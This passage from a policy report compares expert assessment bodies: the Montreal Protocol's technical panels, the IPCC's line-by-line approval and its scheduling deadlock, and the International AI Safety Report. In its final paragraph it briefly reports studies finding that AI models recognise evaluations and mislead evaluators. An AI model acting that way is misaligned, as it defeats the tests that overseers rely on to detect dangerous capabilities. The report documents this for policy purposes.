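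The wording of the test supports this argument, and so do the American stocks. The evidence that industry captured the committee itself is weaker. The committee recommended less than the United States wanted, and American delegates criticised it for that. The United States had the most users, so it would have had little reason to complain if the committee had simply been speaking for them. In 2004 the Parties revised the committee's procedures and gave it standard assumptions, such as maximum doses, so that it would treat nominations more consistently. Growers seem to have had more influence through their government, which wrote the nomination and then negotiated over the result, than through seats on the committee.

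The defence of industry experts rests largely on the panel's earlier record. Edward Parson argues in his history of the treaty that engineers from companies using CFCs could judge substitutes in ways that regulators and academics could not. The engineers knew, for instance, which cleaning process would damage a circuit board, and they could find out what their competitors had managed. He also stresses that members had to defend their claims to colleagues who understood the technology. A company could send someone to argue for delay, but that person would struggle to call a substitute impossible when another member's firm was using it.

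His book came out in 2003, before the first methyl bromide exemptions took effect, so he could not test this argument against them. The incentives were also different. Electronics companies could save money by giving up CFC solvents, and chemical companies could sell replacements. Strawberry growers had little reason to discover that an alternative worked, because switching meant higher costs or lower yields, while competitors in Mexico could legally use methyl bromide for another ten years.

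The panel also emphasises its practical knowledge. TEAP told governments in July 2026 that its volunteers cover all areas of the production, consumption and use of controlled substances, and maintained that it is always "policy neutral". It can cite the steady fall in methyl bromide exemptions as evidence that case-by-case review worked. That argument is reasonable, but nobody can know how much faster growers would have switched if the Parties had refused more of the early requests.

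Quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation shows roughly what happens without such review. The methyl bromide committee reported in 2026 that the world had phased out 62,000 tonnes of the chemical, but that its concentration in the air had stopped declining because quarantine and pre-shipment uses continue. These uses have no deadline and no annual test, even though the committee says effective and safer alternatives exist. India and Pakistan have increased their consumption considerably over the past decade, while China and New Zealand have cut theirs sharply. This comparison favours the critical-use system, even though its test was weak. It also shows that the committee, whatever its members' interests, openly reported that a legal use of the chemical is often unnecessary.

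### Newer disputes over halons and inhalers

The next major dispute over exemptions may be about halon-1301, which aircraft carry to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. The fire suppression committee told governments in July 2026 that recycled supplies would run out around 2035, plus or minus four years. Aircraft now in production will depend on the gas for at least 50 years. The committee suggested that the Parties might want to change the process for nominating essential uses, and India asked for a simpler one.

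The European Union and the United States have already approved a possible replacement, 2-BTP, for some uses. According to the committee, the aviation industry will not commit to 2-BTP unless it is confident that the chemical has a long-term future, because regulators may restrict it as one of the PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals that includes some very persistent and toxic ones. The industry is the best source on what it is willing to invest in, but it also has a commercial reason to present regulation as the obstacle. Governments cannot easily tell how much of the delay is due to regulatory uncertainty and how much to the industry's commercial interests.

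At the same meeting, TEAP argued that the public wrongly assumes all PFAS behave like the most harmful ones, and it called for regulators in different jurisdictions to align their approaches. Many refrigerants and their replacements count as PFAS under the broader definitions, so this view is convenient for companies such as AGC. It may also be correct, since the chemicals differ greatly. But calling for regulatory alignment is close to the policy advice that TEAP's rules forbid, and a panel that includes an AGC manager and a volunteer for a fluorochemical trade association will struggle to persuade sceptics.

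Inhalers are a more favourable example of the same overlap. Many use HFCs to propel the drug, and the medical committee reported in 2026 that the first inhaler with a much less warming propellant, made by AstraZeneca, had gone on sale in the United Kingdom. An AstraZeneca employee on the committee can explain, as few outsiders could, what it took to reformulate the drug and get it approved. He also has an interest in whether governments press other manufacturers to follow. Because the company's interest here favours faster change, a European regulator might see no problem. But India, which has its own inhaler manufacturers, complained at the July meeting that intellectual property was a barrier to adopting the new propellants.

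### The 2026 funding estimate

The panel's estimates of funding needs affect countries' interests more directly than companies'. Every three years, richer countries replenish the Multilateral Fund, the treaty's fund for developing countries. Before each replenishment, the Parties ask the panel how much will be needed.

The task force for 2027 to 2029 had 18 members and a consulting expert, according to TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). Twelve members came from developing countries, which can receive money from the fund. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Replenishment Task Force (Decision XXXVII/6) Members*, one co-chair, Suely Carvalho, is an independent expert who used to direct the Montreal Protocol unit of the UN Development Programme. That agency runs projects for the fund, and the estimate includes its core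 costs. These connections mostly favour a higher figure, just as growers' interests favoured larger exemptions. They also reflect where the relevant experience is, because people who have never run such projects would struggle to estimate their costs.

| Amount for three years | Million US dollars |
|---|---|
| Previous replenishment, 2024 to 2026 | 965 |
| TEAP's estimate for 2027 to 2029, May 2026 | 1,282 to 1,755 |
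| Latest estimate when the Parties met in November 2026 | 1,230 to 1,692 |
| Agreed in November 2026 | 695 |

Donors objected to the May estimate at the working group's July meeting in Bangkok. The United States said the estimate was based on "scenarios that are maximalist", and Australia pointed out that the previous replenishment had far exceeded what developing countries needed. Canada, Japan and the European Union wanted figures based on actual consumption. China, Indonesia, Lebanon and Türkiye replied that needs were growing and the replenishment should match the needs TEAP had identified.

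The main technical disagreement was whether to calculate funding needs from a country's baseline or from its current use. Suppose a country has a baseline of 100 tonnes of HFCs, must get down to 90 by 2029 and now uses 80. It needs money to eliminate 10 tonnes if the calculation starts from the baseline, but none if it starts from current use, unless demand is growing fast enough to take it past 90. TEAP started from the baseline and explained that its terms of reference required this. The Ozone Secretariat records that the Parties had asked for a method based on compliance and independent of the fund's business plan, so the assumption that some governments later complained about came from the Parties' own request.

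TEAP made other assumptions itself. It assumed that all 19 developing countries yet to ratify the Kigali Amendment would do so, and admitted that this was optimistic when Japan asked about it. It also kept an old 15% deduction for foreign ownership of factories, and some delegations wanted it to review that figure.

A group of delegates spent five days negotiating what further analysis to request from the task force. They asked it to test different assumptions about HFC baselines, the timing of national plans and the cost of controlling HFC-23, and to use cost data from the past six years. Some wanted to add the effects of digital technology, but others, including the secretariat, said the task force was already overstretched.

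After all this work, the estimated range in November was only about 4% lower at both ends. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) attributes the November range to TEAP, while KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) attributes it to the campaign group EIA. TEAP is the more likely source, since it was due to publish a supplement in September and the EIA itself recommended a replenishment of about $965 million.

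At the 38th Meeting of the Parties, in Kigali, governments agreed on $695 million. The Ozone Secretariat reports that this includes $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over from earlier funding. The total is 28% below the previous replenishment and 57% of the low end of TEAP's range.

The large carryover supports the donors' claim that the last replenishment was bigger than the fund could spend in three years. It does not show that countries didn't need the money, because they may have been slow to prepare projects or get them approved. The Ozone Secretariat calls the new package adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it failed to reflect real needs. TEAP gave both sides common figures to argue over, but governments settled on an amount far outside them, so what donors were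 willing to pay clearly mattered more than the panel's calculations.

### The dispute over reorganising the panel

In 2023 the Parties asked TEAP to suggest new ways to organise its work, given the balance and workload of its committees. Two years later in Nairobi, the Parties could not agree on a decision (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025). The British delegation recalled in July 2026 that the discussion had begun at the 22nd meeting, in 2010.

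Much of the argument was about the medical and chemicals committee. TEAP wanted to turn the committee's two working groups into formal subcommittees. Britain and the European Union preferred two separate committees, arguing that the medical and chemical work each needed dedicated attention. Australia objected to senior experts sitting on both the panel and a committee. Senegal wanted more members from African countries and more turnover, and Saudi Arabia wanted a clear assessment of the effects before any change in membership.

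TEAP had asked the committees whether they needed restructuring. When the United States questioned this, the panel admitted that the committees' answers might be biased. The refrigeration committee told delegates it was "working extremely well". Experts can be attached to the body they serve on as well as to their employers. This conflict of interest is small compared with those of chemical companies, but no disclosure form covers it.

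The Parties settled part of the matter in Kigali, where they agreed to restructure the medical and chemicals committee and to hold some technical meetings in person less often. The methyl bromide and foams committees will report only every two years unless the Parties need something sooner. The lighter schedule makes sense for methyl bromide now that critical-use requests are small, but it will also mean fewer reports on the quarantine uses that have kept emissions from falling.

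### Using experts whose employers have a stake

Governments could not have avoided these conflicts of interest by appointing only academics and officials, because most of the people who know whether a substitute works in a factory, a field or an aircraft work for organisations that use the old chemical or sell the new one. An AI panel will face the same difficulty with staff from AI companies. The ozone record suggests that industry experts are most reliable when some of them work for companies that would profit from change and can contradict those whose employers would lose by it. Methyl bromide users faced fewer such opponents, and the most useful evidence against their claims came from countries that had already stopped using the chemical.

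Growers and agronomists can say what an alternative costs and how much of a crop it saves, but deciding whether the remaining loss justifies more damage to the ozone layer is a political judgement. The "significant market disruption" criterion combined the technical question with the political one. A committee can give better advice if governments first decide how much loss they will accept, and then ask it whether ending a particular use would cause more than that.

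Disclosure helps governments question advice, but they also need evidence outside the interested party's control. For methyl bromide, that would have meant publishing the size of American stocks before anyone authorised new production. The committee is now asking for more accurate national data so that it can compare reported use with emissions measured in the air, as scientists have done for CFC-11 and HFC-23. Paying for independent experts from richer countries to attend would also help, and the travel costs would be modest.

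## The IPCC and what its size buys

Governments choose the questions for the ozone panels and leave the final text to the experts. In the IPCC, which WMO and UNEP founded in 1988, governments take part at almost every stage. The "panel" is the 195 member governments, which meet about twice a year and decide by consensus. The scientists who write the reports are not members.

### The Sixth Assessment in numbers

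The IPCC works in cycles of five to eight years. The most recent complete cycle, the Sixth Assessment, ran from 2015 to 2023. Three working groups each wrote a report, and the IPCC also published a final synthesis and special reports on narrower subjects. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) puts the whole assessment at about 8,000 pages. That is roughly 16 times the length of the 2022 ozone assessment. The figures in the table come from the IPCC's announcements of the three working group reports.

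| Working group | Authors | Review comments | Works cited (about) | Summary approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: physical science | 234 | 78,007 | 14,000 | August 2021 |
| II: impacts and adaptation | 270 | 62,418 | 34,000 | February 2022 |
| III: cutting emissions | 278 | 59,212 | 18,000 | April 2022 |
| Total | 782 | 199,637 | 66,000 | |

Outside experts and governments submitted about 255 comments for each author. Authors are unpaid, as on the ozone panels. The central secretariat has only 15 staff, as Hughes explains in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a paper on what a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance (AMR) could learn from the IPCC. Each working group also has a support unit of five to ten people, funded by the government of its developed-country co-chair.

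The IPCC is large mostly because its scope is broad, running from cloud physics to carbon taxes. Government approval adds little to its size, because delegates approve only the summaries line by line, and the summary of the synthesis report is 34 pages. An assessment with a narrow scope could therefore use line-by-line approval and stay small.

### How line-by-line approval works

Governments take part long before the final session. They decide to commission a report, agree its outline, nominate authors and comment on a draft. The bureau, an elected group of experts, selects the authors from the nominations.

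Governments endorse IPCC reports in two ways under the panel's rules. They "accept" a full working group report, which means they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed each line. They "approve" its Summary for Policymakers, which means they have agreed on every sentence with the authors.

At an approval session, the draft summary appears on a screen and the chair goes through it one sentence at a time. Any delegation can object or suggest other words. The authors then say whether the change is consistent with the chapters behind the summary. If delegations still disagree, a smaller group of delegates and authors rewrites the sentence and brings it back. The chair moves on once nobody objects. If consensus is impossible, the rules allow the report to explain the differing views and, on request, to record them.

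Under these rules, authors can refuse a sentence that contradicts their chapter, and governments can block one they dislike. A government can therefore get a true statement removed more easily than it can get a false one inserted.

In practice few governments use this power. About 120 attend a typical plenary, and Hughes reports that only around 40 are active in making decisions and approving documents. Many developing countries have no national climate assessment and rely on the IPCC's, but they have the least say in its wording.

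### A dispute over one adjective

The best-known argument over a single sentence took place in Madrid in November 1995, when delegates met to approve the physical science summary of the Second Assessment. The sentence was about whether people had already changed the climate. The relevant chapter, led by the American climate scientist Ben Santer, had compared the observed pattern of warming with the pattern that models predicted from human emissions, and concluded that the two matched too well for natural variation to be a likely explanation.

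Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected that the evidence was too preliminary. Hughes reports that observers saw both delegations dealing with the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, in ways that seemed to delay the meeting. The IPCC later restricted interventions by outside groups in approval sessions.

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the argument narrowed to one adjective. The IPCC authors wanted to call the human influence "appreciable". Participants at the meeting tried many alternatives before Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair, suggested "discernible". The approved sentence was "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate".

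The change weakened the claim. "Appreciable" suggests a large influence, whereas "discernible" means only that scientists can distinguish the influence from natural variation. The weaker word was arguably more accurate, since scientists had detected a human effect but could not yet say how much of the warming it explained. The objecting governments did not get the finding removed and ended up agreeing to it.

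After the meeting, Santer revised his chapter in response to comments and to make it consistent with the summary, as the IPCC's procedures required. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review by changing a chapter that scientists had already approved. The accusation was unfair, but governments' involvement had made it easier to present ordinary editing as political interference.

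The IPCC strengthened its finding on human-caused warming as evidence accumulated, even though every version needed approval from its member governments, including Saudi Arabia. In 2001 governments agreed that most of the warming of the previous 50 years was "likely" due to greenhouse gases. In 2021 they agreed that it was "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the climate.

### How far approval binds governments

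The main argument for the procedure is that governments can't easily disown a text they have approved. Buck and colleagues write that governments usually do not question the approved view in the UN climate talks, which also work by consensus. A German news agency report in Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026) likewise says that once governments adopt the findings, they count as facts that all governments recognise. Negotiators can then argue about who should cut emissions without first arguing about whether the planet is warming.

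Taking part also teaches officials about the subject. To comment on a draft, a ministry has to find people who understand it and settle on a national position. Hughes argues that this gives governments a sense of ownership before the final session begins. A body that only sent governments its finished report would lose this benefit.

A government's approval of an IPCC summary does not guarantee that it will support the report later. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC special report on 1.5°C of warming. At the UN climate talks in Katowice that December, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. The United States had already stated that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. The conference eventually welcomed only the report's "timely completion".

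So these governments could approve a text and still resist giving it any weight. But they argued mainly about the report's status and did not reopen its conclusions sentence by sentence, so approval seems to have protected the report's content better than its influence. This has happened more than once. Civillini (2024), in *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk*, notes that Saudi Arabia and other countries rich in fossil fuels have opposed strong recognition of IPCC reports in the negotiations.

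The Parties to the Montreal Protocol act on the ozone panels' findings without approving the text. But fewer governments stood to lose from ozone controls than from cuts in fossil fuels, so the ozone case doesn't show that the IPCC would be equally trusted if governments stopped approving its text.

### Does approval change the science?

Mach, Freeman and colleagues made the most systematic study of this in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016). They compared drafts with approved texts and found that summaries generally grew during government review and approval, by 17 to 53% overall. In the one summary they followed through every stage, authors made most of the changes before the final session, in response to written comments. Changes at the session tended to add policy relevance, examples and finer distinctions in the experts' judgments.

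This is evidence that delegates do not routinely gut the summaries. Some of the researchers had helped to run the IPCC working group on impacts, so they knew the process well but also had a stake in it. But the researchers also found that the text shrank on politically sensitive subjects where governments could not agree.

At the 2014 session in Berlin on cutting emissions, for example, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income level, which would have drawn attention to growth in middle-income countries. The Harvard economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that delegates had cut about three-quarters of the text in its part of the summary. He said they deleted anything that made even one government uncomfortable. The material stayed in the full report, but a minister who read only the summary would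 not have seen it.

Critics disagree about which way the IPCC errs. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) notes accusations that the IPCC makes overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Others call it alarmist. Its projections have been more accurate for some quantities than for others. *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) found that global temperature had risen about as the IPCC projected, but sea level was rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, 60% faster than the IPCC's central projection of 2.0.

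The low projection for sea level came from the models the scientists used, so it does not show that governments weakened the science. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that scientists themselves lean towards cautious estimates because their profession values restraint. If they are right, an assessment written without governments would still have some of this caution. The IPCC's most embarrassing mistake, however, was an overstatement. A 2007 chapter claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and this claim was not in the summary that governments approved.

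The effect of approval on later negotiations can't be tested cleanly, because every IPCC summary goes through the procedure and there is no unapproved version for comparison. The evidence suggests that approval makes summaries longer and more qualified, and sometimes removes findings that divide governments. There is little evidence that it makes the remaining statements wrong.

### The deadlock over the Seventh Assessment

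The IPCC spends little time in approval sessions. The four sessions for the main reports of the Sixth Assessment took about seven weeks in total, less than 2% of the cycle. The requirement for consensus has caused much longer delays in planning the Seventh Assessment, which began in July 2023.

Governments meeting in Istanbul in January 2024 decided that the three working group reports would appear in 2028 or 2029 and the synthesis by late 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029*. They left the exact dates for later, and by October 2026 they had failed to agree on them at six consecutive meetings. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, says governments normally approve such timetables in "a matter of minutes" (Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026)).

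The dates matter because of the global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. The second stocktake ends at the UN climate talks in November 2028. The European Union, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports before then. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and several others want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come out in 2029.

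At the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa, delegates reduced seven proposals to four. The dates in the table come from Bomzan (2026), *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions | All before the November 2028 talks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | Yes |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | No |
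| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | No |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | Yes |

The fastest and slowest options for the last report are only ten months apart, and governments have spent nearly three years arguing about them. Bomzan notes that even under the fastest option, only the physical science report could be ready for the stocktake's technical phase, which ends in June 2028. The other two reports could still inform the political decisions in November.

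Countries that want more time have a reasonable argument. Authors joined the assessment only in August 2025, so the fast options give them about three years or less. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, says a very quick process would not be inclusive. Scientists in poorer countries often lack research assistants, and Hughes describes authors who could not access the journals they were supposed to assess. India and Russia add that tying the reports to a negotiation politicises them.

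Critics see a simpler motive, since some of the most vocal supporters of delay are large producers or users of fossil fuels, and an updated report would put more pressure on them in 2028. Both explanations can be true, because Kenya and Saudi Arabia may have different reasons for supporting a delay. Zambia weakened the case that inclusion requires a delay by suggesting that the IPCC could meet the earlier dates and still protect developing countries' participation if it avoided overlapping reviews and gave those countries more support (Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026)).

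Long meetings also favour large delegations. The 2025 session in Hangzhou ran more than 30 hours over schedule, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). In Addis Ababa, delegates from several developing countries and small islands had to leave for their flights before the end. The IPCC considered paying for two delegates from each developing country instead of one, but its secretariat estimated that this could raise the cost of completing the assessment by up to a quarter (UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*).

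Some governments also tried to influence the content early, when they negotiated the outlines of the three reports in Hangzhou. According to Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025), IPCC vice-chair Diana Ürge-Vorsatz wrote afterwards that delegates had challenged, replaced or deleted terms such as "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels". An outline affects which experts the bureau looks for and what they write about, although it does not determine what a chapter concludes.

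The dispute spread to money. The United States, the IPCC's largest funder, left in January 2026, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes a "serious funding crisis" after governments failed in October to agree a budget for the rest of the cycle. They met again online in early December and agreed a budget for 2027 only. They postponed the decision on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027 (Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026)).

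The authors have so far kept working despite the deadlock, and nearly 120 of the 664 signed an open letter promising to continue. But the deadlock has made it harder for authors to plan around a large unpaid commitment.

These problems result from requiring every government's consent to the IPCC's schedule and budget, not from disputes over the wording of a summary. An assessment could have line-by-line approval without that requirement. The Montreal Protocol avoids most of the problem because the treaty sets the schedule.

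### Calls for an IPCC for AI

The IPCC was the obvious model when governments began to worry about advanced AI. Two weeks before the 2023 Bletchley summit, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023) argued that politicians did not understand what they were being urged to regulate. The panel would regularly report which AI models existed, what they could do, what risks they posed and how they might develop over the next three years. It would do no original research and propose no policies. Companies would have a trusted body to report to, and the panel would use public information where companies refused access.

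They wanted computer scientists and researchers to staff and lead it, "rather than political appointees or diplomats". That describes the IPCC's authors, but its governing panel consists of government representatives. The body they describe, with a narrow technical brief and experts in charge, is closer to the ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel. Their article does not mention government approval, so the body would also lack the step that is supposed to stop governments from disowning the IPCC's findings.

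The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, rejected the idea after the summit. CEI's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* argues that the IPCC exaggerates risks, that pressure to conform pushes sceptical scientists aside, and that governments can fill author teams with people who share their ideology. It also warns that an AI panel could end up approving models before companies release them.

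The point about author teams has some basis, because governments nominate authors. But the bureau selects them, and oil exporters have the same veto over the final text as every other government, which should limit exaggeration. The warning about approving models applies to a regulator. The IPCC has no power to license anything, and governments could set up an assessment without that power. The concern about groupthink is harder to dismiss for AI, because experts disagree much more about its largest risks than climate scientists do about the causes of warming. Forcing AI experts to agree on one text could hide that disagreement.

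Pouget and colleagues make the fullest case for copying the IPCC, but only for half of the task. Their 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, drew on a workshop Carnegie held with Oxford researchers. They argue that no single body can be fast, scientifically independent and politically accepted everywhere. Involving more governments brings wider support but slows the work. Relying on peer-reviewed research protects quality but leaves out the newest information, much of which AI companies keep to themselves.

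They therefore recommend two reports. The UN would produce one through a process like the IPCC's, with deep involvement of member states, a cycle of several years and a broad scope that includes AI's benefits. Independent scientists would write the other, on the risks of advanced AI, at least once a year. Governments could endorse the questions for this second report but would have little influence on the answers. Another organisation, such as the OECD or the International Science Council, would host it, and the UN could formally request it as evidence.

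This division addresses the speed problem, because the yearly report would not have to wait for the UN. But it relies on governments taking the independent report seriously when they write their own. A government that disliked a finding could accept the yearly report and then block that finding in the UN summary. Pouget and colleagues admit that the IPCC model may be too ambitious, because later imitations have had less influence and the IPCC has become more politicised. They wrote this in 2024, before most of the failed meetings on the Seventh Assessment. The UN has since chosen a different design for its AI panel.

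Pouget and colleagues also considered and rejected a lighter arrangement, modelled on the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation. Governments supply data to that committee and comment on drafts but do not approve its reports. Pouget and colleagues think this works because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions, neither of which would be true of AI. The ozone treaty's technology panel is a partial counterexample, since economic questions are central to its work and governments do not approve its reports either.

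*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who wanted better numerical estimates of AI risk. Participants liked the idea of an IPCC-style body that would compare risk models from independent teams and publish an overall view. They also thought that consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk, and that AI developers would have strong commercial reasons to exert similar pressure. The paper states that the IPCC has understated the pace of climate change, which the evidence on temperature and sea level only partly supports. It does not test whether government pressure caused any understatement.

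The workshop's concern is still reasonable for AI, even if the climate example is weaker than the workshop suggests. Climate scientists can measure temperature and sea level without data from oil companies, and can later show that a summary was too cautious. An AI panel would depend on developers for much of its evidence, and the catastrophes it tried to estimate might have no precedent to check against, so excessive caution would be harder to detect and correct.

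Participants generally agreed that experts should update risk estimates when the evidence changes substantially, for example after the release of a much more capable model, and not only on fixed dates. An AI panel could do this only if its experts were free to publish an update without first getting every member government to agree on its timing.

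## The International AI Safety Report: independent science without a treaty

Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, but its writers decide what it contains and can publish an update when they think the evidence has changed enough. The ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) has similar control over its text. But the AI report is not produced under a treaty, so no government has a duty to consider it.

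### The Bletchley mandate

On 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, 29 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to support an international report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The host's statement, the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), limited the report to summarising existing research within a "narrowly defined scope", without policy recommendations. Its only deadline was the next summit. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report and offered to run the secretariat.

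The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedure in February 2024. Each participating country nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each report and sees a near-final draft. The chair appoints the writers and makes the final decision on the report's scope and wording. He and the secretariat first try to get the panel to agree, and members who still disagree can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

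The UK government described these principles as inspired by bodies such as the IPCC, but their rule on who controls the text is roughly the opposite of the IPCC's. A government at an IPCC approval session can block a sentence it dislikes, while a panel member who fails to persuade Bengio can add a footnote but can't remove anything.

Those rules formally covered only the first report and its interim version. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state in the second edition that the writers, led by the chair, "jointly had full discretion" over the content, and that the panel gave only technical feedback. The chair still has ultimate responsibility.

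This gives one person more influence than anyone has over an ozone assessment. The SAP has four co-chairs endorsed by the Parties, whereas a single government chose Bengio. He also co-chairs the UN AI Panel (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026), so the two international assessments are less independent of each other than they look. Bengio has warned publicly for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, and a sceptical government could object to the report on that ground alone.

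The choice of contributors partly answers this objection. The senior advisers to the second edition include Geoffrey Hinton, who shares Bengio's fears, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the report's writers.

### Five publications in under two years

| Publication | Date | People | Time taken | Summit |
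|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 experts | About 6 months from the commission | Seoul, May 2024 |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 experts | About 8 months from the interim report | Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | 18 writers and the chair | Not stated | None |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | 13 writers and the chair | Not stated | None |
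| Second full report | February 2026 | Over 100 experts | About 12 months, including planning | New Delhi, February 2026 |

The figure of 96 for the first full report comes from Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement by the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* rounds it to 100. (Mila describes all 96 as nominated by governments and international bodies, which was true only of the advisory panel.)

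The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has 92 named authors, but only 33 of them are writers. The rest are 32 panel members, 24 senior advisers, Bengio and two people who advised him. Nearly all the writers are at institutions in Europe and North America. The panel is far more diverse, with members from countries such as Kenya, Indonesia and Chile, but its members only comment. The secretariat is about the size of the IPCC's central secretariat, with 14 named staff, nine at the UK's AI Security Institute and five at Mila.

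The second edition took about half as long as an ozone assessment, partly because it went through less review. Specialists commented on early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups reviewed a combined draft. Each chapter of the 2026 ozone assessment went through four reviews.

The AI report's writers can also use evidence sooner. The ozone authors could cite only papers that a journal had accepted, but the 2024 rules for the AI report allow high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed. Without that exception, the writers would have to leave out most of what AI companies disclose about their newest models. But the exception also means relying on claims that outsiders often cannot check. The writers put an asterisk beside references that come largely from AI companies, so readers can at least see where this happens.

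Companies have a smaller role in the report than on the ozone treaty's technology panel. Eighteen companies reviewed the second edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none of the 33 writers lists a developer of general-purpose AI as an employer. This avoids the conflicts of interest that arise when a refrigerant manufacturer's manager co-chairs a committee, but it also means the report has fewer people who know first-hand how a company trains and tests its models.

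### Why one report a year was too slow

The Key Updates were not part of the original plan. The first (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) updates the January 2025 report and covers what AI systems can do and the resulting risks. It explains that significant changes in AI can happen within months or even weeks, too quickly for a yearly publication. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers safeguards and how companies manage risk.

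These short reports are close in form to the ozone panels' replies on CFC-11 and HFC-23, except that nobody asked for them. The AI report's writers chose their own subjects, so they could respond to new evidence without waiting for a government to notice it, but no government was expecting their findings.

Even the updates go out of date quickly. The first, in October 2025, reported that the 50% time horizon for software and reasoning tasks had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. The report's second edition used a stricter standard of reliability, under which the horizon rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour. METR, the research organisation that maintains the measure, later put the 50% horizon of a model it evaluated in March 2026 at 16 hours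 or more, which is about seven times the October figure and at the limit of what its tasks can measure.

No further update or edition appears to have come out in the months after February 2026. A September article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, covers a presentation of the February edition at Daystar University.

### Stating disagreement, and changing a finding

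The 2024 rules require writers to say where experts agree, and where and why they don't. The January 2025 report, for example, set out three opinions on whether people could lose control of AI: that it was implausible, that it was likely, and that it was fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The IPCC would try to settle on one statement and attach a level of confidence to it. Listing the opinions is more honest when experts are this divided, but it is less helpful to a minister who has to choose a policy.

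In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues tried to be more specific by using scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the US-based Forecasting Research Institute. They consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems speed up AI research.

The finding on biological weapons changed more clearly. The interim report of May 2024 concluded that the few available studies gave no clear evidence that AI made it easier to obtain dangerous pathogens than the internet already did. Bengio and colleagues report in the second Key Update that by November 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. The second edition lists this among the year's main developments and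 reports that AI systems match or outperform experts on some relevant laboratory knowledge, such as finding the fault in a virology protocol.

The evidence therefore moved from "no clear sign of danger" to "no clear sign of safety". This is a real change, but it does not show that a novice has built anything with AI's help. The references for the companies' decisions all carry the asterisk, which means the report relied on the developers' own accounts. But extra safeguards are expensive and annoy customers, so companies had little reason to add them unless they were really concerned.

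Confidence in the tests fell over the same period. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that "a small number of studies" had found models recognising that they were being evaluated and misleading the evaluators, mostly in laboratory settings. Four months later, the second edition reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This also affects the biological finding, because a test that finds no dangerous skill is less reassuring if the model may have recognised it as a test.

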